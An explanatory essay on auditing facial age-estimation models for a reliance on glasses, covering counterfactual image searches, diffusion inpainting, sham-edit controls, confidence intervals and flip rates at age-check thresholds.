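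The 1,688 frames can give a precise average for Grother in that pair of glasses, but they contain no information about how the effect varies between people or between pairs of glasses. The border pictures suggest it would be a mistake to generalise from him, since three of the same six algorithms appear to give lower ages with glasses there.

Even for one person, a single pair of pictures is weak evidence. NIST also ran the algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself daily since 2000 in nearly the same pose. Although he had usually aged by one day between consecutive pictures, the age estimates changed by 1.6 to 2.9 years on average, depending on the algorithm. A two-year difference between one photograph with glasses and one without could therefore easily be noise. Averaging over 100 independent pairs would make the noise ten times smaller.

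Hanaoka reported that by April 2025, NIST had expanded its data from one person to frontal videos of 482 people for studying the effects of such nuisance factors. Robin Tombs, the chief executive of Yoti, said that many models estimate higher ages when a person wears glasses, according to Biometric Update's *Regula tops NIST facial age estimation benchmark in first appearance*. He was promoting his company's model at the time, so this is weaker evidence than NIST's measurements. He also urged NIST to repeat its test of glasses and expressions with teenagers and young adults, which would be useful because age checks affect them most.

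### Real age and apparent age

All six algorithms also overestimated Kalina's age by roughly five years for most of the period the photographs cover. NIST couldn't explain this. He may look older than he is, in which case people would make the same mistake. Researchers call the age people guess from a picture the apparent age.

The APPA-REAL dataset, published in 2017, contains 7,591 photographs, each with the person's real age and about 38 guesses of their age on average. Averaging the guesses cancels much of the disagreement between viewers, but it preserves any mistake that most of them share.

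Glasses could cause such a mistake. A person guessing a stranger's age is in the same position as the regressor in the small model. Someone who has noticed, even unconsciously, that glasses go with age may add a few years when they see them. If viewers overestimate wearers' ages more than other people's, however, the reason may be that the wearers' skin looks older, not that they are wearing glasses. A better experiment would use photographs of the same faces with and without glasses, and show each viewer only one version of each face so that nobody recognises it and repeats an earlier guess.

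The distinction matters because some developers train age estimators on apparent ages. Suppose annotators judge everything else about a face correctly but add two years for glasses. A 40-year-old with glasses then gets the label 42. A regressor that learns these labels perfectly will also add two years for glasses, even if glasses and real age are unrelated in the training photographs.

More data or a better view of the face wouldn't remove this dependence, because a model that predicts apparent age more accurately also copies the annotators' habit more closely. A clearer view of the face would reduce the reliance on glasses if the labels were real ages. Testing the model on other apparent ages wouldn't expose the problem either, because the model would agree with the annotators, while a model that correctly ignored glasses would seem to make mistakes.

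## Using generative models to search for what moves a prediction

NIST compared photographs with and without glasses because its researchers suspected that glasses mattered. An auditor without that suspicion could test a list of attributes, such as the 40 labels in CelebA, but would miss any feature not on the list. Counterfactual search doesn't need a list, because the auditor only picks a prediction, such as 80 years, and a program alters a photograph until the model outputs it. Anything that changed in the photograph may be something the model relies on. Ha and Bender came to suspect glasses this way when they searched for versions of young faces for which their regressor predicted an old age, and the altered faces often had glasses on.

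### Why a regressor needs a reference value

For a model $f$ and a photograph $x$, the search looks for a new image $x'$ that minimises

$$L\big(f(x'),\tilde y\big)+\lambda\, d(x',x).$$

The loss $L$ penalises the gap between the prediction and a target $\tilde y$, the distance $d$ penalises departures from the original photograph, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. If $f$ is a classifier that sorts faces into young and old, the target is the other class. The search can stop once the image crosses the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes.

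A regressor has no decision boundary, and almost any alteration to a face changes the estimated age a little. The auditor therefore has to say how large a change needs explaining by setting a target age, called the reference value. Ha and Bender take this idea from Letzgus and colleagues' work on explaining regression. In their example, the question of why an item costs 1,200 dollars becomes much clearer when somebody adds "instead of the usual 1,000".

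Keeping $x'$ close to $x$ doesn't guarantee a useful answer. A 256 by 256 colour image consists of 196,608 numbers. Suppose changing any one of them by a single brightness level, out of 255, could raise the estimated age by 0.0003 years. Changing all of them at once would then add about 59 years, and nobody would see the difference. Such images, called adversarial examples, expose a weakness in the model, but an auditor can't learn anything about glasses from them. Search methods therefore use a generative model to keep $x'$ among images that look like real photographs.

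### The regressor and its frozen features

The regressor is a DenseNet, a convolutional network in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers directly. Ha and Bender trained its new output layer on imdb-wiki-clean, a cleaned version of IMDB-WIKI. They rescaled ages to between 0 and 1 and cropped the faces to match CelebA-HQ, a set of larger, sharper CelebA portraits on which they ran the searches. If 1 stands for 100 years, the validation error of roughly 0.05 is about five years. In the small model, an ideal regressor with that error would add only about three years for glasses.

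The frozen layers came from a classifier used in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023). For CelebA-HQ, that paper used a DenseNet from *STEEX* (Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, 2022), trained to recognise CelebA's "Smile" and "Young" labels but not its eyeglasses label. For smaller CelebA images, it used another DenseNet, which seems to have had an output for each of the 40 labels. The *STEEX* network is the more likely source, because the new regressor was meant for CelebA-HQ.

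Even without a glasses label, training could have made that network sensitive to glasses, because CelebA portraits with glasses are less often labelled young. Its features may therefore have linked glasses with age before the regressor was trained on any ages. If one frozen feature responds to both dark frames and wrinkles, the new output layer can't give them separate weights. The ages in imdb-wiki-clean may then only partly explain the dependence on glasses.

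If the other DenseNet was the source, its features would almost certainly encode glasses in a form that a linear layer can use. This would make glasses easy for the regressor to use but also easier to ignore, since the output layer could weight the relevant features so that their effects cancel out.

### AC-RE: searching among pixels

AC-RE, short for Adversarial Counterfactual Regression Explanations, adapts the classifier search of Jeanneret and colleagues, known as ACE. It starts from a copy of the photograph and works as follows:

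1. The program adds moderate noise to the copy, up to step 5 on a scale of 25.
2. A diffusion model removes the noise in five steps. This filters out faint adversarial patterns but preserves the layout of the face.
3. The regressor estimates the age of the filtered image, and the program calculates the squared gap between this estimate and the reference value.
4. The program traces the gap back through the regressor and the denoising steps to find which way each pixel value should move. It then shifts the values by one brightness level in that direction.
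5. These steps repeat until the estimate is within 0.05 of the reference value, or five years on a 100-year scale.
6. The program marks the areas that changed most, restores the original photograph everywhere else, and uses the diffusion model to blend the two.

Steps 1 to 5 minimise $\big(r(F_\tau(x'))-\tilde y\big)^2$, where $r$ is the regressor and $F_\tau$ is the noising and denoising filter, and stop when $|r(F_\tau(x'))-\tilde y|\leq 0.05$. Unlike ACE, AC-RE has no distance penalty. Ha and Bender tried one and found that it kept the search from changing the predicted age.

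The blending comes after the stopping rule, so the prediction for the finished image may differ slightly from the intended one. Blending also slightly alters images that need no change. For example, AC-RE made small changes to a face when the regressor's prediction already matched the reference value of 20.

### Diff-AE-RE: searching a semantic code

The other method, Diff-AE-RE, relies on a diffusion autoencoder instead of altering pixels directly. The autoencoder turns an image into two codes and can rebuild the image from them. The semantic code $z$ is a relatively short list of numbers that captures high-level content, such as the shape of the face. The stochastic code is a noise map that holds the remaining fine detail. Ha and Bender used an autoencoder that Preechakul and colleagues had trained on FFHQ, a collection of portraits from Flickr.

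The search keeps the noise map fixed and adjusts only the semantic code. At each step, the autoencoder rebuilds the face from the adjusted code $z'$, the regressor estimates its age, and an optimiser changes $z'$ to lower

$$\big(r(\hat x(z'))-\tilde y\big)^2+10^{-5}\,\lVert z'-z\rVert_1,$$

where $\hat x(z')$ is the rebuilt image. The last term is the distance penalty. It adds up the absolute changes to the numbers in the code, which favours changing a few of them and leaving the rest alone. The stopping rule is the same as for AC-RE.

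Without the penalty, the faces changed drastically, sometimes in ways that had no clear meaning. Penalising pixel differences instead left both the image and the predicted age almost unchanged. Glasses cover many pixels, so adding them incurs a large pixel penalty, but it may take only a small change to the semantic code. Whether a search finds glasses can therefore depend on how it measures the size of a change.

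### What the two searches changed

Ha and Bender first tried AC-RE and Diff-AE-RE on a problem with a known answer. The images showed a small red square on a grey background, and a regressor estimated how bright the red was. An ideal search would change the square's colour and nothing else. On average, AC-RE changed the background by 0.012 and Diff-AE-RE by 0.032. In one example, Diff-AE-RE also moved the square slightly.

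For the portraits in CelebA-HQ, they set the reference value to 80 for faces labelled young and to 10 for the others.

| Result on CelebA-HQ | AC-RE | Diff-AE-RE |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the regressor and the oracle regressor | 0.260 | 0.184 |
| FID (lower means more like the original photographs) | 30.9 | 26.7 |
| Attributes changed, out of 40 | 2.68 | 3.61 |
| Faces still recognised as the same person | 93.1% | 80.1% |

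The oracle regressor is a second DenseNet with all its layers retrained for age. If a search only exploited a quirk of the first regressor, the oracle's estimate should stay near the original age. On a 100-year scale, the two models' estimates differed by 26 years on the AC-RE images and by 18 years on the Diff-AE-RE images. These gaps are large even for searches that are often meant to move an estimate by several decades, although the estimates would differ somewhat on unedited photographs too.

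A small gap wouldn't prove that a change is related to ageing. If both regressors learned from photographs in which glasses are more common among older people, both may raise their age estimates when glasses appear. The oracle can help expose adversarial noise, but it is a poor check for shortcuts that the two models share.

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of two sets of images, using features from a standard image network. Both methods score better on it than DiVE, the oldest of the classifier searches that Ha and Bender list for comparison, but much worse than the newer ones, including STEEX and ACE. Ha and Bender expected the worse scores, because a classifier search can stop just past the decision boundary. They also list ACE as changing 3.20 attributes, which makes AC-RE's 2.68 look good, but the ACE results they copied are for the smaller CelebA images.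 Jeanneret and colleagues report that on CelebA-HQ, the same version of ACE changed 1.53 attributes and had an FID of 5.31.

A separate network counts the changed attributes by labelling each face before and after the search. Some of these changes may not come from the search. When Jacob and colleagues passed portraits through their own autoencoder without trying to change any prediction, an average of 3.72 attributes changed. Diff-AE-RE uses a different autoencoder, but the result shows that 3.61 changes can't simply be credited to the search.

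A low count isn't always desirable either. In *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022) had already called the measure misleading because it ignores spurious correlations. If a regressor depends on glasses, a search that adds them reveals what an auditor wants to know but gets a worse score for adding them.

The pictures are more informative for this purpose. AC-RE mainly changed skin texture, adding wrinkles to make people look older and smoothing their skin to make them look younger. Diff-AE-RE changed face shape, skin and teeth colour, and accessories. It frequently added glasses to young faces when editing them toward age 80, though Ha and Bender don't report how often.

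They also ran both searches on one face with several reference values. The regressor's original estimate was 20. With Diff-AE-RE, the main difference between the images for 20 and 40 was an earring, with smaller changes to the smile, nose, lips and neck. At 60, the hair was thinner, there were more wrinkles, and the jaw and neck had changed shape. At 80, the lips and eyebrows were thinner and the neck was wider still. A single search from 20 to 80 would not have shown that the earring came first. But this is only one face, and the earring may be there for reasons unrelated to the regressor.

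### Earlier and newer searches

Diff-AE-RE adjusts the whole semantic code at once, while an older method, StylEx, changes one feature at a time. Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues introduced StylEx in *Explaining in Style* (2021), and one of the classifiers they studied judged people's perceived age. They trained an image generator alongside the classifier so that the generator's internal settings captured what the classifier responded to. They then varied individual settings across many images and ranked them by their effect on the classifier's output. Varying settings individually makes it easier to tell features apart, but StylEx requires a new generator for each classifier. It also measures effects as changes in a classifier's score, whereas effects on an age regressor would be in years.

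The method in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) also changes one feature at a time, but can reuse a pretrained generator. A large pretrained network converts the image into a vector, and a "dictionary" supplies directions in that vector space, each ideally standing for one concept. The method moves the vector along one direction, as far as the values found in real images allow, and a diffusion model turns the result back into a picture. An edit counts only if it changes the classifier's decision and a second pass through the pretrained network confirms that the intended concept changed.

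A simplified copy of a classifier that distinguishes fireboats from lifeboats predicted that one direction would flip 309 decisions, but only four of those flips passed this check. The method also revealed that a classifier for freight and passenger railway cars relied on the tracks, a shortcut that nobody had reported before. However, the edits that exposed this shortcut often redrew the whole scene instead of just adding rails, so moving along a single direction can change more than one thing in the picture.

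The method can be very fast because it doesn't optimise each image separately. On images of coloured squares, it produced about 48 counterfactuals per second, compared with about 0.03 for ACE. Bender and colleagues tested only classifiers, but a similar procedure for an age regressor could rank directions by the average number of years each adds to the predicted age.

*Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) measures how much each of a set of labelled attributes changes during a search and combines the scores across many images. Applying this to Diff-AE-RE would replace "frequently added glasses" with a number and show whether earrings or hats appeared just as often. The number would still measure only what the search changed, not how strongly the regressor responded to it.

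Other methods restrict the search, which affects what an auditor can discover. Jacob and colleagues keep the layout of the original image fixed, using a map that assigns each pixel to a category such as skin, hair or glasses. Their method can change the look of existing glasses but can't add glasses to a bare face. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) allows changes only in small regions chosen beforehand, so it can add glasses only if those regions cover the eyes.

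*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko et al., 2026) lets users switch named concepts on and off, which could make the edits easier to interpret. But its classifier is part of the generator, so the method isn't designed for auditing an age regressor that someone else has already trained.

### Why a search gives a hypothesis

Searches can show which part of a face a classifier learned from. Jacob and colleagues trained three classifiers to recognise "Young", each from only the top, middle or bottom of portraits, and then ran their search on full portraits. The search mainly changed hair colour for the classifier trained on the top, wrinkles for the one trained on the middle, and facial hair and the neck for the one trained on the bottom.

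But a search can't measure how much a feature matters, because the auditor chooses the total change in advance. A successful search from a predicted age of 20 to one of 80 adds about 60 years whether the regressor depends heavily on glasses or not at all. If glasses add seven years, the rest has to come from wrinkles, hair, face shape and anything else that changed. The final image doesn't show how much each change contributed.

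Glasses can even appear when the regressor ignores them. Suppose that raising one number in the semantic code by one unit increases wrinkles by $a$ and the visibility of glasses by $b$. If the regressor adds $\alpha$ years per unit of wrinkles and $\beta$ years per unit of glasses, the estimated age rises by

$$\alpha a+\beta b.$$

The search raises this number if doing so brings the estimate closer to 80. With $\beta=0$, the regressor doesn't use glasses, but the search still adds them as long as wrinkles raise the estimate and $b$ is positive. This could happen if older people in the autoencoder's training photographs often wore glasses. The autoencoder would then have learned the correlation, and the search would make it look like a fault in the regressor.

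The same problem makes one result from ACE hard to interpret. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) noticed that when ACE made young faces old, it gave some women dark patches on their chins. They attribute this to the correlation between beards and age among men. But we can't tell from the images alone whether the classifier learned to treat a dark chin as a sign of age, which would be a real shortcut, or the diffusion model added something like stubble because it associates stubble with older faces.

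Qiao and colleagues treat the patches as defects and penalise changes to features they identify as spurious. In their experiments on smiles, fewer edits changed the classifier's decision as the penalty increased, which they take as evidence that shortcuts had caused many of the decision changes at lower penalties. The penalty may produce more sensible pictures, but an auditor looking for shortcuts should leave it out because it suppresses the changes that would reveal them.

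Once a search has suggested a feature, the auditor can test it by changing that feature directly. Jeanneret and colleagues noticed that many of their young-to-old edits added a frown, so they photographed one person with and without a frown in the same scene. The classifier's answer switched from young to old when the person frowned. One person is too few to estimate the size of the effect, but the photographs were real, so the result can't be an artifact of an image generator. Ha and Bender followed up their search by painting glasses into other portraits, but they did not run a similar test for earrings.

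## The glasses inpainting experiment and how to measure the shift

To follow up the search, Ha and Bender took portraits from CelebA-HQ's validation set and masked the area around the eyes. They used a commercial program, the getimg.ai Image Editor, to repaint that area with the prompt "a person wearing glasses". They then subtracted the regressor's estimate for the original portrait from its estimate for the edited one. Depending on how the editor works, it may have changed more than the glasses, so glasses may not explain the whole difference.

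### How an editor paints in glasses

The user gives the editor a photograph, a mask and a text prompt. The mask $M$ is an image of the same size as the photograph, with a 1 for every pixel to repaint and a 0 for every pixel to keep.

Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues (2022), in *RePaint*, filled such gaps with an ordinary diffusion model that nobody had trained for the task. Their program starts from pure noise. After each denoising step, it keeps the model's output inside the mask and goes back to the original photograph everywhere else, with noise added to match. If $x^{\text{new}}$ is the model's output and $x^{\text{photo}}$ is the noisy photograph, the combined picture is

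$$x_{t-1}=M\odot x^{\text{new}}_{t-1}+(1-M)\odot x^{\text{photo}}_{t-1},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. The model's input therefore always contains the real forehead, nose and cheeks, so it tends to draw eyes that suit them.

This simple version often matched the surroundings only in texture. In one example, it filled a gap in a picture of a dog with fur that looked right but made no sense there. This happens because the program pastes in the known pixels without regard to what the model has just drawn beside them. Lugmayr and colleagues addressed this by adding some noise back to the combined picture and denoising it again, which gives the model another chance to fit the two parts together. The benefit levelled off after about ten repeats.

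*RePaint* takes no prompt, so a user can't ask it for glasses. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced a design that can follow text and needs much less computing power. An encoder compresses the image, the diffusion model removes noise from the compressed version, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. Stable Diffusion, a popular family of such models, compresses a 512 by 512 colour image from 786,432 numbers to 16,384, arranged in a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers per cell. For inpainting, the program shrinks the mask to the size of the grid and combines old and new cells the way *RePaint* combines pixels.

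The prompt steers the denoising through extra layers that feed the text into the network. At each step, the program usually gets one noise estimate with the prompt and another without it, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{none}}+g\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}}-\epsilon_{\text{none}}).$$

A larger guidance scale $g$ makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. Hugging Face's *Inpainting*, a guide to a widely used set of editing tools, shows results for values from 2.5 to 12.5. The strength setting controls how much noise the program adds at the start, and a low strength preserves more of the person's own eyes. Both settings could affect how heavy the frames look and how much the skin around them changes, but Ha and Bender don't report the values they used.

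### How the rest of the picture can change

*RePaint* leaves the pixels outside the mask unchanged, because its final step copies them from the photograph without noise. Latent diffusion models don't guarantee this, because they encode the image, repaint the compressed version and decode it. Ha and Bender don't name the model behind their editor, but most current inpainting models work this way, according to *DinoLizer* (2025).

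The decoder redraws the entire picture, including the parts the user wanted to keep. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, measured how inpainting altered the fine detail of the background. Encoding and decoding alone, with no repainting, reproduced 97% of the change, and the denoising added less than 2%. In one of their examples, the mask covered only a nose, but the area around an eye was also distorted. Images with more fine detail tended to have larger errors.

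Repainted cells can also affect pixels beyond the mask. In many models, each cell of the compressed image corresponds to a block of 8 by 8 pixels, so the shrunken mask can't follow an edge that runs through a block. The decoder also spreads information between blocks. Bradbury and Zhong (2025), in *Your Latent Mask is Wrong*, changed single cells in the autoencoder of FLUX, a newer image generator, and decoded the result at 256 by 256 pixels. About half of the change fell within 16 pixels of the cell, and 90% within about 105 pixels. They also found halos along the edges of masks and colour shifts far from them. In older autoencoders, such as Stable Diffusion's, changes spread less far.

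Some changes come from resizing the portrait and blending in the edit. Stable Diffusion's inpainting model was trained on 512 by 512 pixel images, while Ha and Bender's portraits are 256 by 256, so an editor built on it may enlarge a portrait and then shrink it. Many tools also blur the edge of the mask to hide the join. Hugging Face warns that models trained for inpainting are more likely than general ones to alter the area outside the mask, because they are trained to produce a natural transition.

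A final compositing step can undo all of this outside the mask. If $\hat x$ is the decoded picture and $x$ the original, the program outputs

$$M\odot\hat x+(1-M)\odot x.$$

*Preserve the Hard, Regenerate the Rest* (2026) uses this step to keep chosen parts of training images bit-for-bit identical, though the join may look less natural. Nebioglu and colleagues note that several popular tools, including Photoshop's Generative Fill, already restore the background in a similar way. Ha and Bender don't say whether getimg.ai did so. An auditor can check by subtracting the original picture from the edited one and looking for differences outside the mask. Either way, the eyelids and the skin around the eyes are new, because they lie inside the mask.

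### What Ha and Bender found

Adding glasses raised the estimated age by seven years on average, and by at least about five. For one face, the estimate rose by eleven years. The effect appeared stronger for men, which Ha and Bender take as a possible sign of bias in the training data.

The average shift is larger than the regressor's validation error of about 0.05, or five years on a 100-year scale, but that error doesn't measure the noise in the shift. As with NIST's pairs of photographs, whatever makes a person look older than they are affects both estimates and drops out when we subtract one from the other, so a shift of one year could be real even if the regressor is usually off by five.

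Ha and Bender describe the edited portraits only as a subset of the validation images, without stating how many there were or how they chose them. They give no interval for the average. They also don't report a sham edit, in which the editor repaints the eyes without adding glasses, so some of the seven-year shift could come from the repainting. They had already trained an oracle regressor for their searches, but they give none of its estimates for the portraits with glasses, so we don't know whether those shifted too.

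The code and models are public, so other researchers can run the same regressor on new edits. Reproducing the original edits would be harder, because the editor is a commercial service whose underlying model may have changed and the prompt doesn't specify the style of the frames.

### The paired shift and the net shift

Let $f$ be the regressor, $x_i$ the original portrait of person $i$, and $x_i^{g}$ the same portrait after the glasses edit. The paired shift and its average over $n$ people are

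$$d_i=f(x_i^{g})-f(x_i),\qquad \bar d=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n d_i.$$

Ha and Bender report this quantity. Sarridis and colleagues define the effect of their appearance changes in the same way and call it the "mean predicted age shift".

A sham edit should match the glasses edit in everything except the glasses. The auditor uses the same mask, model, strength and guidance scale, but changes the prompt to something like "a person". Many tools also accept a negative prompt, which lists things to avoid, and "glasses" could go there. It also makes sense to reuse the random seed, the number that fixes the starting noise, so that both edits start from the same noise pattern. If $x_i^{s}$ is the portrait after the sham edit, the sham shift is $s_i=f(x_i^{s})-f(x_i)$ and the net shift is

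$$u_i=d_i-s_i=f(x_i^{g})-f(x_i^{s}).$$

The estimate for the original portrait cancels, so the net shift is the difference between the estimates for two repainted pictures. Any effect that repainting has on both pictures also cancels.

*PRISM* (2025) describes a simpler check for an editor of medical images. The editor reconstructs an image without changing its content, and a classifier gives nearly the same outputs for the original and the reconstruction. This check can catch errors from encoding and decoding, but it can't replace a sham edit in the glasses test because it doesn't repaint any part of the picture, including the person's eyelids and skin.

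Before averaging the shifts, the auditor should confirm that the glasses edits contain glasses and the sham edits don't. If one edit in ten fails to add glasses and leaves the estimate unchanged, a true average shift of 7 years will be measured as 6.3. Dropping the failed edits solves this, but it can bias the sample if the editor fails more often on certain faces, such as those with hair over the eyes. The auditor should therefore report how many portraits were dropped.

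### Removing glasses

The test can also remove glasses from people who already wear them. Weng and colleagues' method for classifiers removes a suspected shortcut from images that have it and adds it to images that don't. If glasses raise an age regressor's predictions, removing them should give a negative shift.

Comparing the effects of adding and removing glasses can reveal an effect of repainting even without a sham edit. Suppose glasses raise the regressor's age estimate by 5.4 years, and repainting the eyes adds 1.6 years whether or not glasses appear. Adding glasses then raises the estimate by $5.4+1.6=7.0$ years, but removing them lowers it by only $5.4-1.6=3.8$ years. The average of the two sizes is 5.4 years because repainting increases the first change and reduces the second by the same amount.

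This only works if glasses have the same effect on both groups, which may not be true. People who wear glasses tend to be older, and real frames may look different from generated ones. Removing glasses is also harder for the inpainting model, which has to fill in whatever the frames and reflections were hiding. It is safer to give the removals their own sham edit, which repaints the eyes but leaves the glasses on, and to report the two directions separately. There are also far fewer faces available for removals than for additions, because only about one in 15 CelebA portraits includes glasses.

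### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. An auditor makes a glasses edit and a sham edit to portraits of five people and records how much each edit changes the estimated age.

| Person | Shift after glasses edit (years) | Shift after sham edit (years) | Net shift (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| E | 7 | 2 | 5 |
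| Average | 7.0 | 1.6 | 5.4 |

The raw average happens to equal Ha and Bender's seven years, but 1.6 of those years appear even without glasses, leaving a net shift of 5.4 years.

To see how precise this average is, the auditor calculates the standard deviation of the five net shifts, which is 0.89 years. Dividing by $\sqrt5$ gives a standard error of 0.40 years. The 95% interval is then

$$\bar u\pm t\,\frac{s_u}{\sqrt n}=5.4\pm2.78\times0.40,$$

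or about 4.3 to 6.5 years. In a large sample, the multiplier $t$ would be 1.96. It is higher here because five values also give only a rough idea of the standard deviation.

The interval for the raw average is wider, from 5.0 to 9.0 years. In this example, faces that shift more after the glasses edit also tend to shift more after the sham edit, so subtracting the sham shift removes the variation the two shifts share. If an auditor made the sham edits on five other people, the subtraction would not remove this variation, and with the same spread of values the standard error would be 0.87 years instead of 0.40. If the two shifts were uncorrelated, the subtraction would still remove the average effect of repainting, but the result would be noisier than the raw average.

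The calculation treats the five people as a random sample from a larger group. If the auditor picked them because the glasses looked convincing or the estimates changed a lot, the interval would not apply to that group.

### How many faces a test needs

The invented net shifts are unusually tidy, since four of the five are identical. Real ones will probably vary more, because faces differ and the editor draws different frames. If the standard deviation is $\sigma$ and the auditor wants a 95% margin of $m$ years on either side, the number of faces required is about

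$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{m}\right)^2.$$

With a standard deviation of 4 years and a margin of half a year, this gives $(1.96\times4/0.5)^2\approx245.9$, so the auditor needs 246 faces. For a margin of one year, 62 would be enough. The standard deviation is assumed, and a pilot with a few dozen faces would give a better estimate.

We can conclude only so much from Ha and Bender's numbers without knowing how many portraits they edited. If the smallest shift was five years, the largest eleven and the average seven, there could have been as few as three faces, with shifts of 5, 5 and 11. By similar arithmetic, the 95% interval for the average shift would then run from −1.6 to 15.6 years, which includes zero even though all three estimates rose.

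With four or more faces, the confidence interval would exclude zero regardless of how the shifts were distributed between 5 and 11 years. With ten faces, the margin of error would be at most about 2.1 years, putting the average between 4.9 and 9.1. So unless the test was tiny or the researchers chose portraits with large shifts, the edits almost certainly raised this regressor's estimates. The exact figure of seven years is much less certain, and these calculations can't separate the effect of the glasses from the effect of the repainting.

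### Editing the same face several times

Diffusion models start from random noise, so editing the same portrait twice with the same prompt can produce different frames and different skin around them. The effect of glasses on the regressor's prediction may vary from face to face, and it may also vary with the pair generated. A single edit per face mixes these two sources of variation.

If the average response varies between people with a standard deviation of $\sigma_p$, and repeated edits of one person vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma_e$, then making $k$ edits of each of $n$ people gives an average with the standard error

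$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_p^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{nk}}.$$

Extra edits of the same person shrink only the second term. Let $\sigma_p$ be 3.2 years and $\sigma_e$ be 2.4 years, which combine to the standard deviation of 4 used above. With 400 glasses edits, an auditor could make four for each of 100 people, with a standard error of 0.34 years, or one for each of 400 people, with a standard error of 0.20 years. It is therefore better to edit new faces, if they are available, than to repeat edits on the same ones.

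The auditor should also average each person's four edits first, then calculate the interval from the 100 averages. Treating the four edits as if they came from four people would give a standard error of about 0.20 years instead of the correct 0.34.

Repeated edits show whether the result for one person depends on the frames, which a single edit can't. But the auditor has to keep every valid edit, because choosing the picture with the clearest glasses from each batch would favour heavy frames and probably exaggerate the effect.

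### Men and women

Measuring a difference between groups takes more data than measuring an overall average. With a standard deviation of 4 years in each group, measuring the gap between men and women to within half a year would take 492 men and 492 women, four times as many people as the overall average needs. Ha and Bender don't give separate averages or group sizes with their remark about men. In a small test, one man with an unusually large shift could create the same impression.

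Even a real gap might not come from the regressor's training data, because the editor could draw heavier frames on men than on women when given the same prompt. An auditor could check this by asking for one specific style, such as "thin round metal glasses", and seeing whether the gap remains. Men and women in the sample may also differ in age, so it would help to compare people whose original estimates were similar.

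Testing many groups can also produce false positives. If an auditor compares 20 groups that all respond equally, about one of them should differ from the overall average at the usual 95% level by chance. The auditor can guard against this by choosing the comparisons before looking at the results, or by repeating a surprising one on new faces.

### Whether the shift depends on the starting estimate

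In the small model, glasses add the same number of years at every age, but the effect in a neural network need not be constant. Glasses might add ten years to a face that looks 20 and only two to a face that looks 60. Averaging the shifts separately for each band of starting estimates would show this difference, which the overall average would hide.

This comparison can mislead if it uses raw shifts. Suppose a woman's tired eyes add three years to her estimated age. The editor replaces them with more ordinary eyes, so any edit, even a sham, removes those three years. People with such eyes will be more common among those with high starting estimates, so glasses will seem to add less to older-looking faces even if the true effect is the same for everyone. The net shift largely avoids this problem because the estimate for the original portrait cancels out.

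The starting estimate also affects how harmful a given shift is. Age estimators tend to overestimate the ages of young people and underestimate those of old people. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) reports this pattern on every dataset it covers, with the change from overestimation to underestimation falling between ages 30 and 40. On AgeDB, one of these datasets, the average error ranges from +3.3 years at the young end to −4.8 years at the old end.

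If glasses added seven years to all of that model's estimates, the average error would grow from 3.3 to 10.3 years for the youngest group. For the oldest, it would go from −4.8 to +2.2 years, so the same dependence on glasses would make the model seem more accurate.

### From years to wrong decisions

An age check turns the estimate into a yes or no, so its operator may care less about the average shift than about how many children get through. Sarridis and colleagues measure this with the flip rate. They take the underage people whom a model correctly places below the threshold $\tau$, and count how many of them reach it after an edit:

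$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{\text{number of children with } f(x_i)<\tau\le f(x_i^{g})}{\text{number of children with } f(x_i)<\tau}.$$

A child's decision flips when the shift is at least as large as the distance between the original estimate and the threshold. The flip rate therefore depends on both the original estimates and the size of the shift. Suppose glasses add exactly seven years and the threshold is 13. No decisions flip if the original estimates are all below 6, but every decision flips if they are all between 6 and 13.

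Near the threshold, even a small effect from repainting can change whether someone passes the check. Suppose three ten-year-olds have original estimates of 5, 7 and 12. A glasses edit that adds seven years raises these to 12, 14 and 19, so two of the three pass. With the net shift of 5.4 years from the worked example, the estimates would be 10.4, 12.4 and 17.4, and only one would pass. But a sham edit that adds 1.6 years and no glasses would also let the third child pass, with an estimate of 13.6. An auditor should therefore report the flip rates of both the sham edit and the glasses edit.

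The calculation also needs true ages, because an estimate below 13 is only correct if the person is under 13. CelebA-HQ has a label for "Young" but no ages, so we can't calculate a flip rate from Ha and Bender's portraits. We could still count how many estimates cross a given threshold.

Flip rates need confidence intervals too. Like NIST, Sarridis and colleagues use bootstrapping, in their case with 1,000 resamples. If an auditor has several edits of each child, each resample should draw whole children with all their edits, because the edits don't count as separate people. With one edit per child, a simple formula approximates the margin of error. If the prediction flips for 20 of 100 correctly judged children, the rate is 20%, with a 95% margin of about eight percentage points. Narrowing the margin to two points would take more than 1,500 children.

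## Whether an edit changes only the glasses

A collateral change is anything an edit alters besides the attribute the auditor wanted to alter. Subtracting the shift caused by a sham edit removes the effect of collateral changes that occur whether or not the prompt asks for glasses. It doesn't remove the effect of changes that occur only when the prompt asks for glasses, such as a few extra wrinkles. An auditor could easily mistake that effect for the effect of the glasses.

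### Traces of the editor

Training on ordinary photographs does not teach a regressor to ignore the traces that encoding and decoding leave in an edited picture. If the decoder slightly smooths the skin, for instance, the estimated age may fall because smooth skin usually belongs to young people.

Alavi addressed this problem in PEEL, a procedure that looks for a classifier's shortcuts by editing suspected features and measuring how much the classifier's score changes. Redrawing part of a picture with a diffusion model is enough to change the score, so PEEL compares each edit with a "null edit" (Alavi's term for a sham edit), which redraws the same region using a prompt that describes what is already there. A feature counts as a shortcut only if editing it changes the score significantly more than the null edit does. For a portrait without glasses, the null edit's prompt might be "uncovered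 eyes", which is safer than "no glasses" because image generators often fail to apply the word "no".

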